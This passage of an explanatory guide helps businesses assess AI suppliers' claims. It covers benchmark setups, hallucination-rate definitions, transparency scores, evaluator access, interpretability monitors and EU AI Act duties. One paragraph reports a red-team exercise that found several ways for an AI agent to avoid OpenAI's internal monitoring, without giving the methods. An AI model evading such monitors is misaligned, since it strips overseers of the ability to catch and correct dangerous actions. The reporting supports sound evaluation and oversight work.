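| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its standard score in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and gives Claude's score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Comparing Astra's 100% with Claude's 79% would suggest that Astra was far ahead, but on the same setup it was almost nine points behind.

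ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, published both scores for the earlier GPT-6 Astra on the day of its launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9%, so someone reading it wouldn't know that the score depended on the setup. The score is real, though, and The Next Web's headline overstates the software's role, since the model still had to solve the puzzles.

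OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the official setup, where the software discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The Decoder reports that OpenAI argued a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical setup. ARC Prize replied that a common setup without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. Both arguments are sound, but they suit different decisions. The standard scores are the better starting point for an operator comparing several developers' models. If the operator plans to build on OpenAI's software with the same features switched on, the adapted score is closer to what it will use, though neither score is evidence of how well a model answers refund questions.

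ARC Prize reports top scores only on private and semi-private sets of questions (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Keeping these questions out of public view makes models less likely to have trained on them. A high score on public questions is weaker evidence unless the developer has checked for overlap with the training data.

### What a "hallucination rate" counts

The name of a measure can also mislead. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its maximum effort setting. The firm takes only the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, so the figure doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers were false. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), the firm reported a rate of 4% for Google's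 Gemini 4 Argon.

The number of wrong answers also depends on how many questions the model gets right. The table applies the two rates to 1,000 questions, using invented accuracy figures.

| | Model with a 59% rate | Model with a 4% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 450 |
| Wrong answers | 236 | 22 |
| Questions declined | 164 | 528 |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 28% | 5% |

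The first model gives more right answers and more than ten times as many wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *w* points and declining scores zero, the first model scores 600 − 236*w* and the second scores 450 − 22*w*. The second scores higher when *w* is more than about 0.7. It suits a service that can pass declined questions to staff, while the first may suit someone who wants ideas and will check them anyway.

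A model with a lower rate can still give more wrong answers, because the rate is a percentage of only the questions the model didn't get right. On a 1,000-question test, a model that got 950 right and had a 59% rate would give about 30 wrong answers, while one that got 450 right and had a 10% rate would give 55. Readers therefore need the accuracy as well as the rate, and ideally the share of given answers that were wrong.

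### How much developers disclose

Wan and colleagues' index gives each company a score out of 100, with one point for each kind of information it discloses adequately. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still discussed the December 2025 edition. In that edition, the average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four others formed a middle group that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release.

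The fall partly reflects changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, explains that the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, two of which came last. But openness also declined. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

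A high score shows that a company publishes a lot, not that its model is accurate or safe. An operator can't tell from IBM's 95 whether IBM's model would answer refund questions better than one from the middle group, but IBM could probably answer more of the operator's questions about how it built the model. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, perhaps because such customers ask for this information before they buy.

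### What outside evaluators can see

Some outside evaluators, including Wan and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute, work only from public documents and questionnaires. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey, according to The Straits Times, so a low grade may reflect a company's failure to respond as well as poor practice.

Other outside evaluators have the same access to a model as paying customers. They can test its answers thoroughly, but they can't see its parameters, its training data or the safeguards around it. They may also risk a legal dispute if they try to break those safeguards, so Wan and colleagues check whether companies publish a policy on legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Only some companies let outsiders test a model before release, when the results could still affect whether to release it.

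A few evaluators get much deeper access. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, describes one case in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor AI agents inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that, when they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards during training. No customer could have discovered this by using ChatGPT. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

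"Independently tested" may describe anything from an afternoon with the public chatbot to weeks inside the company, so an evaluator's report should state which version the evaluator tested, for how long and with what access. It should also disclose who paid for the evaluation and whether the developer could block publication.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to work out what it is doing. Their methods could help check whether a model is honest, because they don't rely on what the model says about itself. In earlier experiments, for instance, probes could sometimes identify a model's final answer before its reasoning trace revealed it.

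On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from trying to explain models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey writes that fully accounting for a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such translation tools as a basis for monitors on its working systems, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

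An imperfect monitor can still be useful behind another safeguard. Suppose one safeguard misses 10% of dangerous actions and an interpretability monitor misses 20%. If they fail independently, the two together miss only 2%. If the monitor misses everything that gets past the first safeguard, they still miss 10%. A developer that reports using several safeguards should also report whether it has tested them together.

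Customers can't run these tools on a model whose parameters are private. Outside researchers can study models with public parameters, but they need the developer's cooperation to study the others. Most users therefore have to judge claims about a model's inner workings by their source, too.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosures. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but much of the Act already applies. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the dates.

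| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content | 2 August 2025 |
| Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on the market) |
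| Companies must meet the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Companies must meet the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A "provider" in the Act is a company that supplies an AI system under its own name, so an airline with its own chatbot may be one. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* points out that a provider doesn't have to announce that its chatbot is an AI system if this is obvious from the context. A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers and companies that use AI systems must also support their staff's understanding of AI, although the Act doesn't specify a level of knowledge.

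Operators gain some rights to information. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must give businesses that build on them documentation about the models' capabilities and limitations, with exceptions for some open-source models. Under the amended Article 25, if a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also disclose known limitations and failure modes and allow access for testing. Article 25 gives no such rights to a company that runs an ordinary refund chatbot. The duty is also among the postponed rules, and a provider can avoid it by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

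Regulators can find out more about an AI system than customers can. The EU's AI Office can demand information, carry out inspections and impose repeated penalties, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. National authorities remain responsible for most others, which would usually include an airline's chatbot built on another company's model. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how well it uses that power.

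The Act gives users less. They must be able to learn that they are talking to an AI system, and they can complain to an authority if they think someone has broken the rules, but they have no right to a correct answer. Moffatt would have learned from such a notice that a machine was answering him, but not that the refund rule it gave him was wrong. The Act doesn't provide compensation for such errors, so a European customer in his position would have to rely on other law, as Moffatt did in Canada.

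California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release new models. These reports may show how a developer plans to prevent a disaster, but they won't help anyone estimate how often a chatbot gets a refund rule wrong.

### Questions for a supplier

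An operator can ask for much of this information before it signs a contract, when the supplier most wants its business:

- Which exact version will we get, and how much notice will you give before changing it?
- Which known faults affect our kind of task?
- How did you produce the scores you advertise, and can we repeat the tests?
- Did you check whether the training data contained the test questions?
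- Who outside the company tested this version, what could they see, and who paid them?
- What happens to our customers' conversations, and how soon will you tell us about a security breach?
- Who pays if the model gives a customer a wrong answer?

A supplier with nothing to hide may still refuse to answer a question, because details of its safeguards might help attackers or because it has promised confidentiality to others. A refusal is stronger evidence of bad results when suppliers with bad results refuse much more often than those with good results. Suppose half of all suppliers have good results, and 90% of these answer a question about them, compared with 40% of the rest. A supplier that refuses then has a one in seven chance of having good results. If both groups refused equally often, the chance would still be one in two.

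If a supplier refuses to disclose its evidence, the operator can ask it to share the evidence in confidence, either with the operator or with an evaluator they both accept. This addresses most legitimate reasons for secrecy. If the supplier still refuses, the operator has to treat the risk as unknown. The operator can then avoid using the model for tasks where that risk matters, require the supplier to cover the losses, or buy from someone else.
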